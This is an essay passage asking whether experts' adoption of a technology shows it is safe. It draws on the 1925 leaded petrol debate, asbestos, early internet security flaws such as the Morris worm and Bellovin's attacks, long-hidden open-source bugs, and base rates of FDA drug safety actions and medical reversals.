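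Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that the additive could be a serious menace to public health. It first harmed the workers who made it. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after becoming violently insane. Kovarik, in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, notes that some scientists thought these deaths signaled a danger to the public, even though fuel companies diluted the additive about a thousandfold. Others disagreed, and the deaths weren't enough to settle the question. Henderson (1925), a Yale physiologist, pressed for an official inquiry in letters in February 1925. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales in May, and the Surgeon General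 called a conference in Washington for May 20.

### Satisfied users and worried doctors

At the conference, people who had used leaded petrol without trouble disagreed with people who had studied lead poisoning. Commander Wilson of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics spoke for the users. His crews had mixed the additive into aircraft fuel themselves, at three or four times the usual strength, and he had just flown for ten hours with the exhaust blowing in his face. Nobody had reported any harm. Wilson added that men who used such a fluid would generally object immediately if they thought it dangerous.

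This is the argument from adoption almost word for word, and Wilson's own evidence shows its flaw, which is that the sailors objected to fuels that smelled bad rather than fuels that were poisonous. They had complained so strongly about the smell of two other fuels that the Navy withdrew them, yet they happily spilled leaded petrol on themselves, and it was hard to make them wash it off. Earlier that day, Henderson had explained that chlorine rarely kills anyone because it irritates people so much that they get out of the way, and that hydrogen sulphide drives them off with its smell. He suspected that tetraethyl lead was unusually dangerous partly because it had no such odour.

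City officials had collected similar evidence from garages. In Detroit they interviewed 170 people who had handled the additive or leaded petrol for an average of more than 11 months. Of these, 137 had spilled or splashed it on themselves, and only 16 had felt anything, such as a brief burning or blotches on the skin. The city's health commissioner called the results "entirely negative", but admitted he couldn't judge whether poisoning might appear later.

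David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, gave such reports almost no weight. In the trades he knew, only a few lead workers developed well-known symptoms such as colic or paralysis. Many more had vague complaints like anaemia and poor digestion, or carried lead in their bodies with no symptoms. Henderson thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead, and if he was right, a garage worker could not have been expected to diagnose himself.

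Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would spread about 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year. He wasn't certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted sales to stay suspended until there was proof that it wouldn't. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, knew of no trade that had made its use of lead entirely safe. She argued that nobody could control conditions across a whole country the way a company could in a factory, and she asked the chemists to find a substitute.

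Frank Howard, who represented the Ethyl company, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". He conceded that some experiments pointed to a possible hazard, but said the product, which had been on sale for 27 months, had "a 100 per cent record" in its intended use.

### Kehoe's rule

The company's main medical witness was Robert Kehoe, a physiologist from Cincinnati who had studied the poisoned workers in Dayton. He promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, people should judge something so useful "solely on the basis of facts" and not give it up because of opinions. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes this rule as setting a precedent for letting the lead industry regulate itself.

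Kehoe's rule places the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. That isn't unreasonable, since people can suspect almost anything of a new chemical. But the rule protects the public only if someone independent is looking for the harm and has a good chance of finding it. Otherwise sales continue whether or not the product is harmful, so an onlooker can't infer anything about its safety from continued sales.

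The search was public at first. The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, and the Surgeon General's committee (1926) reported the following January on 252 men in Ohio. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and included a group from two factories with a known lead hazard to check that its methods could detect poisoning. The examiners did not know which fuel each man had used.

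Drivers who used leaded petrol had about the same amount of lead in their faeces as drivers who did not. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had somewhat more than those who did not, with 15% exceeding 0.3 milligrams per gram of ash, compared with 6%. None showed clear symptoms of lead poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

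The committee's work was careful, but most of the men had used leaded petrol for only about two years, and the committee warned that longer use might lead to recognisable poisoning or to less obvious chronic disease. Merewether's 1930 asbestos survey shows how much a study of short exposures can miss. If he had examined only workers with less than five years in the industry, he would have found no definite case of fibrosis.

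The committee wanted Congress to pay for further research and said that the investigation must not lapse, but in practice the industry took it over. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, describes American lead research after the early 1920s as dominated by the industry and particularly by Kehoe, who became the Ethyl company's medical director and ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. For about forty years, Kehoe controlled most of the research that might have supplied the proof of harm he demanded.

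### The missing comparison group

Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that he had found lead even in the excreta of men who could not have had any contact with leaded petrol. The men were in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold it. Edsall thought something must have gone wrong with the work. The Surgeon General's committee then found small amounts of lead in ten government laboratory staff who had no known exposure.

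Kehoe came to regard this background lead as natural and harmless. Clair Patterson, a Caltech geochemist who used lead to measure the age of the Earth, disagreed. He had found lead contaminating his samples wherever he worked. According to Caltech, Patterson announced in September 1965 that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He estimated that people might carry up to 100 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

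If Patterson was right, earlier researchers had never had an unexposed comparison group. They had compared people with a lot of lead in their bodies to people with slightly less, and had called the second group normal. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, presents Patterson as representing the outlook of public health and Kehoe that of industry.

Herbert Needleman, a doctor, supplied some of the most important evidence that lead harms children who show no symptoms of poisoning. In the 1970s he collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth retain lead from past exposure. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on an IQ test than those with the least, and their teachers more often described them as distractible. No parent could have noticed a loss of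 that size in one child. Critics questioned how well he had allowed for differences between families, but later studies in several countries found similar effects.

Use in America was already falling by then, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that most new cars had from 1975 to clean their exhaust. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters, mostly because petrol and food cans contained less lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of between two and three points each. The total is less precise than it looks, because it applies results from small groups to a whole population,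 but the loss was certainly large.

### Separating the causes

**Latency.** Leaded petrol offers a rough test of how much the delay between exposure and visible harm mattered. The concentrated additive drove workers insane within weeks, and within about a year manufacturers had redesigned their plants and Ethyl had withdrawn the small cans of concentrate that garage staff poured by hand. The same companies sold the diluted product for another half century, because its effects were slow and nobody could see them without special tests. Latency is a good explanation for engineers' confidence in asbestos before 1930, but it can't explain their confidence about dusty work after that, because the British survey had already measured the delay.

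Much of the harm fell on people who had not chosen the material. A motorist who bought leaded petrol got a smoother engine, while everyone near the road breathed the exhaust. Even a driver who knew the danger would have protected his own children very little if he alone had stopped using it. Asbestos harmed the people who worked with it, but shipowners, architects and fire officials usually made the decision to use it.

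Research on asbestos and lead also failed in different ways. Asbestos companies withheld some findings, so the published literature that later engineers relied on was less alarming than what the companies knew. With lead, the greater problem was that hardly anyone outside the industry studied the hazards. According to *Gift of God*, a history of the 1920s controversy, public health officials and scientists also came under pressure to minimise them.

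Lack of a substitute was a better excuse for asbestos than for lead. For decades there was no equally good material for brake linings and some kinds of fireproofing, although glass fibre and mineral wool could replace asbestos around many pipes. The Ethyl company's executives claimed that they had no alternative to lead, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false. Kettering himself told the conference that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock, although most of the petrol supply did not. Howard acknowledged that blends with benzol, a coal product now called benzene, made up 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923, but he also correctly pointed out that benzol is a cumulative poison.

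### Benefits and unproven fears

Both products had large benefits. Asbestos surely saved many people from fires in theatres, ships and factories, and it made brakes more reliable. Leaded petrol allowed more powerful engines, including those of Allied fighter aircraft in the Second World War. It was not foolish for an engineer in 1930 to use asbestos against a visible fire risk when inspectors expected to control the lung disease it caused.

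Some of the early fears also went beyond the evidence. Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would make lead by far the greatest industrial poison. He calculated that someone who spent ten hours a day in a busy New York street might inhale half a milligram of lead, about half the daily dose that one authority considered almost certain to cause distinct poisoning. The Surgeon General's committee found no such poisoning among drivers, and the public never suffered an epidemic of lead colic or paralysis. The actual harm was subtler than he described, and it most affected children, whom the 1925 conference had hardly discussed.

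### What an observer could have inferred in 1935

Suppose a careful observer in 1935 thinks there is a 20% chance that asbestos dust commonly scars workers' lungs. She then notices that engineers specify asbestos with complete confidence. Because they have tested its resistance to heat but not its effect on lungs, their confidence lowers her estimate only to about 19.6%, as in the earlier example of delayed harm.

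Then she reads the report by the factory inspectors Merewether and Price. If she thinks their results are even 20 times as likely if asbestos scars lungs as if it does not, her estimate of the probability that it does rises to 83%. She would have reached the same figure if she had ignored the engineers. She should believe the engineers when they say that asbestos stops fires, and rely on the factory inspectors to learn about the dust.

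She could also have worked out that the danger extended beyond the mills. The inspectors had named insulation and shipbuilding, and insurers had been refusing asbestos workers since at least 1918. She could not have known about Simpson's letter, and nobody had yet shown that asbestos caused cancer. Dust control might have seemed sufficient to her, provided someone checked whether it was working.

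Leaded petrol was harder to judge. Sales had resumed in 1926, and after several years of widespread use, exhaust fumes were unlikely to be causing obvious, rapid poisoning, because doctors would probably have noticed. They could still have been causing slow harm. If carmakers and oil companies cited the 1926 report to justify their confidence, an observer in 1935 should have treated their combined views as evidence from one study of 252 men exposed for about two years, and the report itself included a warning. The observer could also have learned that by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had decided to ban or restrict lead paint, largely because of what doctors had seen in children. That was a reason to ask what lead from exhaust pipes might be doing to children in city streets, but almost nobody outside the industry was investigating this.

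## Why did the internet's builders keep using insecure systems?

The people who built the early internet knew a great deal about computers, whereas the engineers who specified asbestos knew little about lungs. The internet's builders published many of the network's weaknesses themselves, yet they went on using it for years without fixing them.

In the 1980s the internet mainly connected universities, government laboratories and research companies. The GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, reported that the network had grown from about 200 listed computers in 1982 to more than 60,000 in early 1989 (GAO 1989). Nobody managed it as a whole. Each site decided how much security it needed, and often left security to a researcher who looked after the computers part-time.

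### What they relied on

Researchers logged in to distant computers with programs such as Telnet, which sent their usernames and passwords across the network unencrypted. Anyone who controlled a machine along the route could read them.

Many sites didn't ask for a password when the request came from a computer they trusted. Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system let users list trusted computers, which it recognised only by their network address or name. People liked this because it saved them from typing and remembering passwords.

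Mail servers passed on messages for anyone without checking who the sender was. This was a courtesy when connections were unreliable, but it later let advertisers send junk mail through other people's machines. Most of the harm fell on the people who received the junk rather than on those who ran the servers.

Much of the software was written in C, a programming language that lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. If a program reserves room for 500 characters and a stranger sends 600, the extra ones overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the location of the program's next instruction, so a carefully written message can make the computer run the stranger's code.

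### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It got in through a memory error in a program that gave out users' contact details, and through a debugging feature of a mail program that let a remote sender run commands. It also guessed passwords, and it spread from infected computers to others that accepted logins from them without a password. By early the next morning it had infected thousands of machines, and its copies were slowing them down.

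The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, or one in ten on the internet. According to GAO, this figure reportedly began with MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected, and someone then applied that share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users around the internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, or about 2–5%.

The worm destroyed no files, although experts told GAO that it could have with a few changes. University programmers had cleared it from most sites within two days. The Harvard researcher estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. Even the higher figure was about a fifth of what the federal government spent on the internet in a year, so a site could reasonably conclude that staying connected was still worthwhile.

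Afterwards, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team to share warnings and fixes. Habits changed more slowly. Some sites kept their lists of trusted computers for convenience, and a month later several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes. That winter, intruders broke into the Mitre Corporation through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Berkeley had sent out a fix in October, and Mitre had installed it on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered.

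### Bellovin's catalogue

Five months after the worm, Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described serious weaknesses in the rules that computers use to communicate over the internet. His paper, *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, explained how an intruder could forge email, divert traffic, or impersonate a trusted computer.

One impersonation attack exploited how two computers open a connection. The server sends the caller a starting number, and the caller has to send it back. If an intruder pretends to be a trusted computer, the server sends the number to the real one, so the intruder never sees it. But Berkeley's software increased the number by a fixed amount every second and again with each new connection. An intruder could therefore make an ordinary connection, see the current number, and work out the next. As long as the real computer was switched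 off or too busy to reply, the intruder could then send commands that the server would run.

Following the official standard would not have solved the problem. The standard called for the number to rise about 250,000 times a second, but Bellovin calculated that an intruder who timed the server's replies would almost certainly succeed within a day. He recommended making the number unpredictable, preferably by encryption.

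Morris, who later wrote the worm, had described this attack in February 1985. Few people paid attention until Kevin Mitnick used it to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher, in December 1994. Network World reported that vendors generally tried to close the hole only after that attack, and that their fixes were incomplete. When the story reached the newspapers, *I would suggest* (Metzger, 1995) referred readers of a security mailing list to Bellovin's "classic paper", which was then almost six years old.

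The Berkeley software's developers had also warned its users. Its manuals had always described this way of identifying computers as very weak, as Bellovin noted in his 1989 paper (reprinted with his new comments in 2004 as *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*). Experts' continued use therefore showed, at most, that they thought it good enough, rather than secure, for the network they had.

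### How long the old habits lasted

In 1993 intruders began collecting passwords from the internet's main long-distance links. Two years later, after a similar attack on his university, the Finnish researcher Tatu Ylönen released SSH, a free program that encrypts the whole login session, including the password.

Unencrypted passwords nevertheless remained common. In 2004 Bellovin wrote that most people still used them to collect their email, although an encrypted method was available. In January 2026, more than 30 years after SSH appeared, Shadowserver, which scans the internet for security problems, found almost 800,000 addresses that seemed to be running Telnet, according to TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks*. TXOne Networks, a security company, used a different method and counted about 214,000, which is still more than three times the number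 of computers on the internet in early 1989.

Those machines are a tiny share of today's internet, and many are old routers and other devices whose owners may not know they run Telnet. They can still be dangerous. Censys' *January 27 Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw in one Telnet server that had gone unnoticed since May 2015 and let strangers take full control without a password.

Part of the delay came from the need for compatibility. Encrypted login works only if the computers at both ends support it, so a researcher who wanted to switch from Telnet had to wait until the sites she used supported it. Because she was not entirely free to stop using Telnet, her use of it was weak evidence of what she thought about its safety.

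### A hazard that waits for attackers

The internet's weaknesses did no harm until somebody chose to exploit them, unlike asbestos, which was scarring workers' lungs long before anyone measured the damage. At first, few people had both the access and a reason to exploit those weaknesses.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 would release a destructive program if given the chance. A network of 2,000 users then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such person. A network of half a million, roughly the size of the internet in late 1988, would contain about 50 on average. The danger is far greater on the larger network even if both run the same software.

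Growth also made attacks more profitable, because stolen passwords were worth money once people shopped and banked online. For years, Bellovin said that routing attacks, which divert traffic by giving false directions, were the only attacks in his paper that nobody had seen in real use. But by 2004 spammers were taking over routes, sending junk mail through them, and giving them up before anyone could trace the mail.

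There were some attackers in the early years, but not many. Bellovin (2004), in *TCP/IP Security Retrospective*, recalls catching his first hackers in 1971, and a teenager broke into several AT&T computers in the 1980s. But Bellovin also describes the internet of 1989 as much friendlier than that of 2004, so the internet's early safety depended as much on the scarcity of attackers as on the system itself.

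Waiting may not reveal a network flaw as it would a hazard with a long latency. Asbestos harms workers regardless of anyone's intentions, but a network flaw can stay harmless for decades and then become dangerous within months, once people willing to exploit it gain access. An assessor in 1985 would have learned less from the network's good record than from asking who could profit from breaking in and how soon they would be connected. The same questions apply to prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

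### Do many users make code safe?

Three famous flaws in very widely used open-source software are hard to reconcile with the argument, often made by programmers, that widely used code must be fairly safe because so many people can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up this argument as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It applies especially to open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

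| Flaw | Software | Released | Discovered | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock | Bash, which runs typed commands | 1989 | September 2014 | 25 years |
| Heartbleed | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | March 2012 | Spring 2014 | 2 years |
| Log4Shell | Log4j, which records events in Java programs | September 2013 | November 2021 | 8 years |

In *Shellshock timeline*, Chazelas (2014) traced the flaw he had discovered to August 1989. Bash let one program pass a small piece of code to another through a text setting, but it also ran any commands that followed that code. Kobrin pointed out on the same mailing list that Bash's author had advertised the feature publicly in September 1989. The web did not exist yet, so strangers had few ways to change such a setting, and Shellshock lay dormant, much like the network's other weaknesses. Web servers later began using these settings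 to pass visitors' text to other programs, which let strangers run commands on the server.

The number of people who use a piece of code can be a very poor guide to how many inspect it. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. A large share of the world's secure websites relied on OpenSSL, but only one person was working on it full-time.

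The Log4Shell flaw in Log4j could make a program fetch and run an attacker's code when it recorded a piece of text. According to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*, it affected more than 35,000 software packages, over 8% of those in the main public collection for the Java language. Many of their developers had included Log4j only because another component needed it, so the packages represented far fewer than 35,000 independent judgments. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* reports that an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud eventually found the flaw.

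These cases became famous because they were so serious, so they may not be typical. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 security flaws in 11 open-source projects. To estimate when each flaw entered the code, they traced the history of the lines that programmers later changed to fix it, and they tested this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known. Flaws lasted about four years on average, but about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL. Both are used on an enormous scale, so use alone can't explain the difference.

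The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,501 days, so about 22% of the remaining flaws disappear each year, however old they are. A flaw that has survived for eight years is about as likely to be fixed in the next year as a new one.

On these figures, a particular flaw has only about a 14% chance of lasting eight years, so years of use do provide some reassurance about any one flaw. But if a program starts with 20 independent flaws, the chance that at least one lasts eight years is about 95%, even if nobody adds any new code, and an attacker may need only one. The true chances are probably higher, because the study could include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

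Ordinary use seems to be worse at exposing security flaws than other kinds of mistakes. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bugs of all kinds in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They took an average of 2.1 years to find, with a median of 0.7 years according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* The Linux security flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted longer, with an average of 4.7 years and a median of 3.7.

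The two studies used different methods and periods, so the comparison is rough. A likely reason for the gap is that users report bugs that crash the computer because crashes annoy them, while many security flaws cause no trouble until someone deliberately sends harmful input. A skilled user can therefore work with the software every day and never come across one of these flaws.

### What heavy use does fix

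Heavy use can still make software safer, because it gives people a reason to look for flaws and pay for repairs. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable over the years. Flaws didn't last as long in Firefox, perhaps because it had more developers, several test versions and a well-developed system for reporting bugs. Yet Firefox also had almost ten times as many flaws for its size, so quick repairs don't imply that few flaws remain.

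Alexopoulos and colleagues were less optimistic about the projects they studied. Across all of them, the average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The pattern of the flaws' lifetimes suggested that developers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them, rather than clearing out old flaws and adding few new ones. In Firefox, however, the age of the flaws did not increase, which fits the findings of Shi and colleagues.

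In PC Gamer's *Linux researcher and developer says there are bugs in your kernel*, Qu concludes that Linux developers are catching new bugs faster while working through about 5,400 that had been hidden for more than five years. Bugs introduced in 2010 took nearly ten years to find and those introduced in 2024 took five months, but Qu explains that this comparison exaggerates the improvement because recent bugs have not had time to stay hidden for ten years.

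Repairs also help only the people who install them. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected unrepaired copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report finds Log4j has become an 'endemic vulnerability'*.

The early builders could also argue that the internet was valuable partly because it was open. A new site could join and run its own machines without a central authority approving its security. The number of connected networks grew from just over 50 to more than 500 in about five years. GAO concluded in 1989 that no available fix would both remove all the vulnerabilities and preserve the access that researchers considered essential. *Packet anonymity is the problem?* (Donelan, 2004) quotes Bellovin's comparison of security problems to bank robberies, which nobody could prevent by redesigning the streets.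 Bellovin thought most security problems came from faulty software rather than the network's openness.

But openness did not require people to send passwords as readable text. In 1989 Bellovin described encryption devices as expensive, often slow and hard to administer, so the builders had some excuse for not using them. They had much less excuse after 1995, because SSH was free and protected passwords without closing the network to anyone.

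## How often does harm surface after experts have adopted something?

Asbestos, leaded petrol and the Heartbleed bug are famous because of the harm they caused. Few people write about a floor tile that builders adopted in 1930 and that never hurt anyone. A list of twenty disasters could therefore include most of the technologies experts have adopted, or one in ten thousand of them. To find out how often expert adoption ends badly, an assessor needs a study that starts with everything experts adopted in some field and then counts the failures.

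Medicine has some of the best studies of this kind, because regulators keep a list of every drug they approve and researchers sometimes retest treatments that doctors already use.

### New drugs

Specialists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the results of trials in patients before the agency approves a new drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted three kinds of event: withdrawals from the market because of safety concerns, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label), and public safety communications from the FDA.

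Seventy-one of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one such event. The median delay between approval and the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it was six years or more. Psychiatric drugs had events at nearly four times the rate of other drugs, after allowing for other differences.

Most of the affected drugs stayed on sale. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals, so at most 1.4% of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a boxed warning tells doctors about a risk while sales continue, whereas a withdrawal means the risk is too hard to manage for the approved use. The 32% therefore covers drugs with a newly recognised risk serious enough for the FDA to act, many of which were still worth taking.

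A looser definition of harm gives a much higher figure. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on early signs of benefit. Counting ordinary new warnings on the label, 69% of the drugs had some safety action, but only 12% received a new boxed warning and 4% left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, also reports that 69% had some safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a serious one.

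Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) made the most recent large count, in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, using the same three kinds of event as Downing and colleagues. They followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and found events for 130 of them (23%). For 39 of those 130, the first event came more than five years after approval. The share may keep rising over longer periods. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and that half of new boxed warnings come after the first seven years.

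How soon a harm surfaces probably depends on how hard people look for it. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval. Among drugs with an event in their first five years, the median delay fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. In the study of cancer drugs, the FDA required follow-up studies with safety analyses for 13 drugs, and 12 of them had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses because it already suspected a problem, so closer scrutiny may not explain the whole difference.

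### Treatments that doctors already used

Doctors can also adopt a treatment that doesn't work. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than a lesser therapy, a result the researchers called a reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

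Most reversed treatments failed to help patients rather than injuring them, but some did cause harm. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of more than 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of the wearers and 1% of the others.

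Reversals make adoption weaker evidence even of usefulness. A carpenter soon notices that a saw doesn't cut, but a doctor whose patient wears stockings to prevent clots and has none can't see what would have happened without them. Most patients have no clot either way, so her experience seems to confirm that the stockings work even if they do nothing.

The 40% is probably too high for medicine as a whole, because researchers choose which practices to retest and have little reason to run an expensive trial of something nobody doubts. A famous journal may also prefer surprising results. Studies with wider samples do find lower rates. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or about 24%. They also checked the reversals against later reviews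 of the evidence, which confirmed 53% of them. For most of the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

The rate was lower still in cancer care. *The frequency of medical reversals* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Doctors had been using the reversed practices for a median of at least nine years, and had used one practice for 50 years.

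Official guidelines let researchers count reversals among all the recommendations made, not just the practices someone chose to retest. Internal Medicine World Report describes a study by Neuman and colleagues of 619 recommendations that American heart specialists had placed in their strongest category. The next version of the guidelines kept 495, downgraded or reversed 57, and omitted 67. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive versions of 129 guidelines on digestive diseases and found only 11 reversed recommendations.

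Counts of reversed guidelines, by contrast, underestimate how often recommendations are wrong, because a useless one can survive for decades if nobody tests it. For one of the 11 reversals, neither the original advice nor the new advice cited any study. Among the heart recommendations, those based on several randomised trials lasted best.

### The search for false alarms

Lists of disasters also leave out feared hazards that turned out not to exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such false alarms in 88 cases where someone had alleged that a government regulated a risk needlessly. They agreed with the allegation in only four.

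Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain how they reached that number. The chapter is part of a European Environment Agency series whose first volume contained only missed hazards. That volume's editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. For the later study, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Their full list of cases breaks down as follows.

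| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The activity carried some other risk | 7 |
| Acting against the risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The share of alarms that were false depends heavily on the definition. Counting every disputed case and every alarm that led to no regulation as false would bring the total to 47 of 88, or 53% instead of 5%. That would be too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. But the group also includes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which most people would call a false alarm.

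Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as known causes. Cox suggests this may be why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

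Cox's objection is a good reason to treat four as a minimum. The study also required strong evidence of no danger before counting a case as a false alarm, but could count one as disputed merely because the evidence was thin. On the other hand, the 88 cases came mainly from a few writers who were looking for overreaction, so false alarms should be more common among these cases than among warnings in general. Even so, a striking number of the writers' examples were real risks.

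Writers with different aims and definitions can reach the opposite result. PJ Media's opinion piece *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) reports that Green and Armstrong examined 26 past alarms and judged every one false. They also counted an alarm as false if the remedy did more harm than the supposed problem, so an alarm about a real hazard could count as false. The article presents the alarm over the insecticide DDT as unfounded, but Hansen and Tickner list DDT as a real risk.

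A fairer method is to choose the cases before judging how they turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of Allan Mazur's book of the same name, describes how he did this. He took 31 controversies of 1948–1971 from an earlier researcher's list, then judged them with a generation of hindsight. Mazur found that warnings from scientists working in conventional ways at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners.

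### Feared technologies that held up

Only two of the four agreed false alarms concerned a technology that people wanted to use. One was the sweetener saccharin. The United States required a warning label on it from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those cancers does not apply to people. The other was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, but reviews since the early 1980s have found such food safe for consumers.

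The other two were mistaken forecasts about a crop disease and swine flu. In 1976 leading American experts unanimously backed mass vaccination against a flu epidemic that never came. After about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

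Mobile phones are a better example of a technology that spread widely without the feared harm appearing. Hansen and Tickner placed them among the disputed cases in 2013, partly because there was too little evidence about people who had used them for more than ten years. The 2024 review for the World Health Organization included such long-term users and found no increase in brain cancer among them.

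Approved genetically modified crops were another disputed case. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Their committee compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it, and saw no pattern of harm. But it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers.

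These outcomes don't prove that adoption was good evidence at the time. Engineers who used mobile phones in 1998 could not have detected a slow rise in brain tumours. If one technology in five has a serious hazard, a person who trusts every technology will be right 80% of the time.

### Base rates and what is missing from them

Each study supports a base rate for the things it counted.

| Group | Outcome | Share | Source |
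|---|---|---|---|
| New US drugs, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | Downing and colleagues |
| New US drugs, 2001–2019 | The same | 23% | Doernberg and colleagues |
| Retested practices, one journal | No better than a lesser therapy | 40% | Prasad and colleagues |
| Retested practices, three journals | The same | 24% | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
| Retested cancer practices | The same | 13% | Haslam and colleagues |
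| Strongest heart recommendations | Downgraded or reversed | 9% | Internal Medicine World Report |
| Alleged needless regulation | Allegation judged correct | 5% | Hansen and Tickner |

A reasonable starting estimate is that a newly approved American drug has a 23–32% chance of turning out to have a risk that prompts one of these FDA actions within about a dozen years. This estimate already accounts for expert approval, so lowering it because experts approved the drug would count that approval twice. The 5% figure isn't comparable because it is a share of complaints about regulation rather than of technologies.

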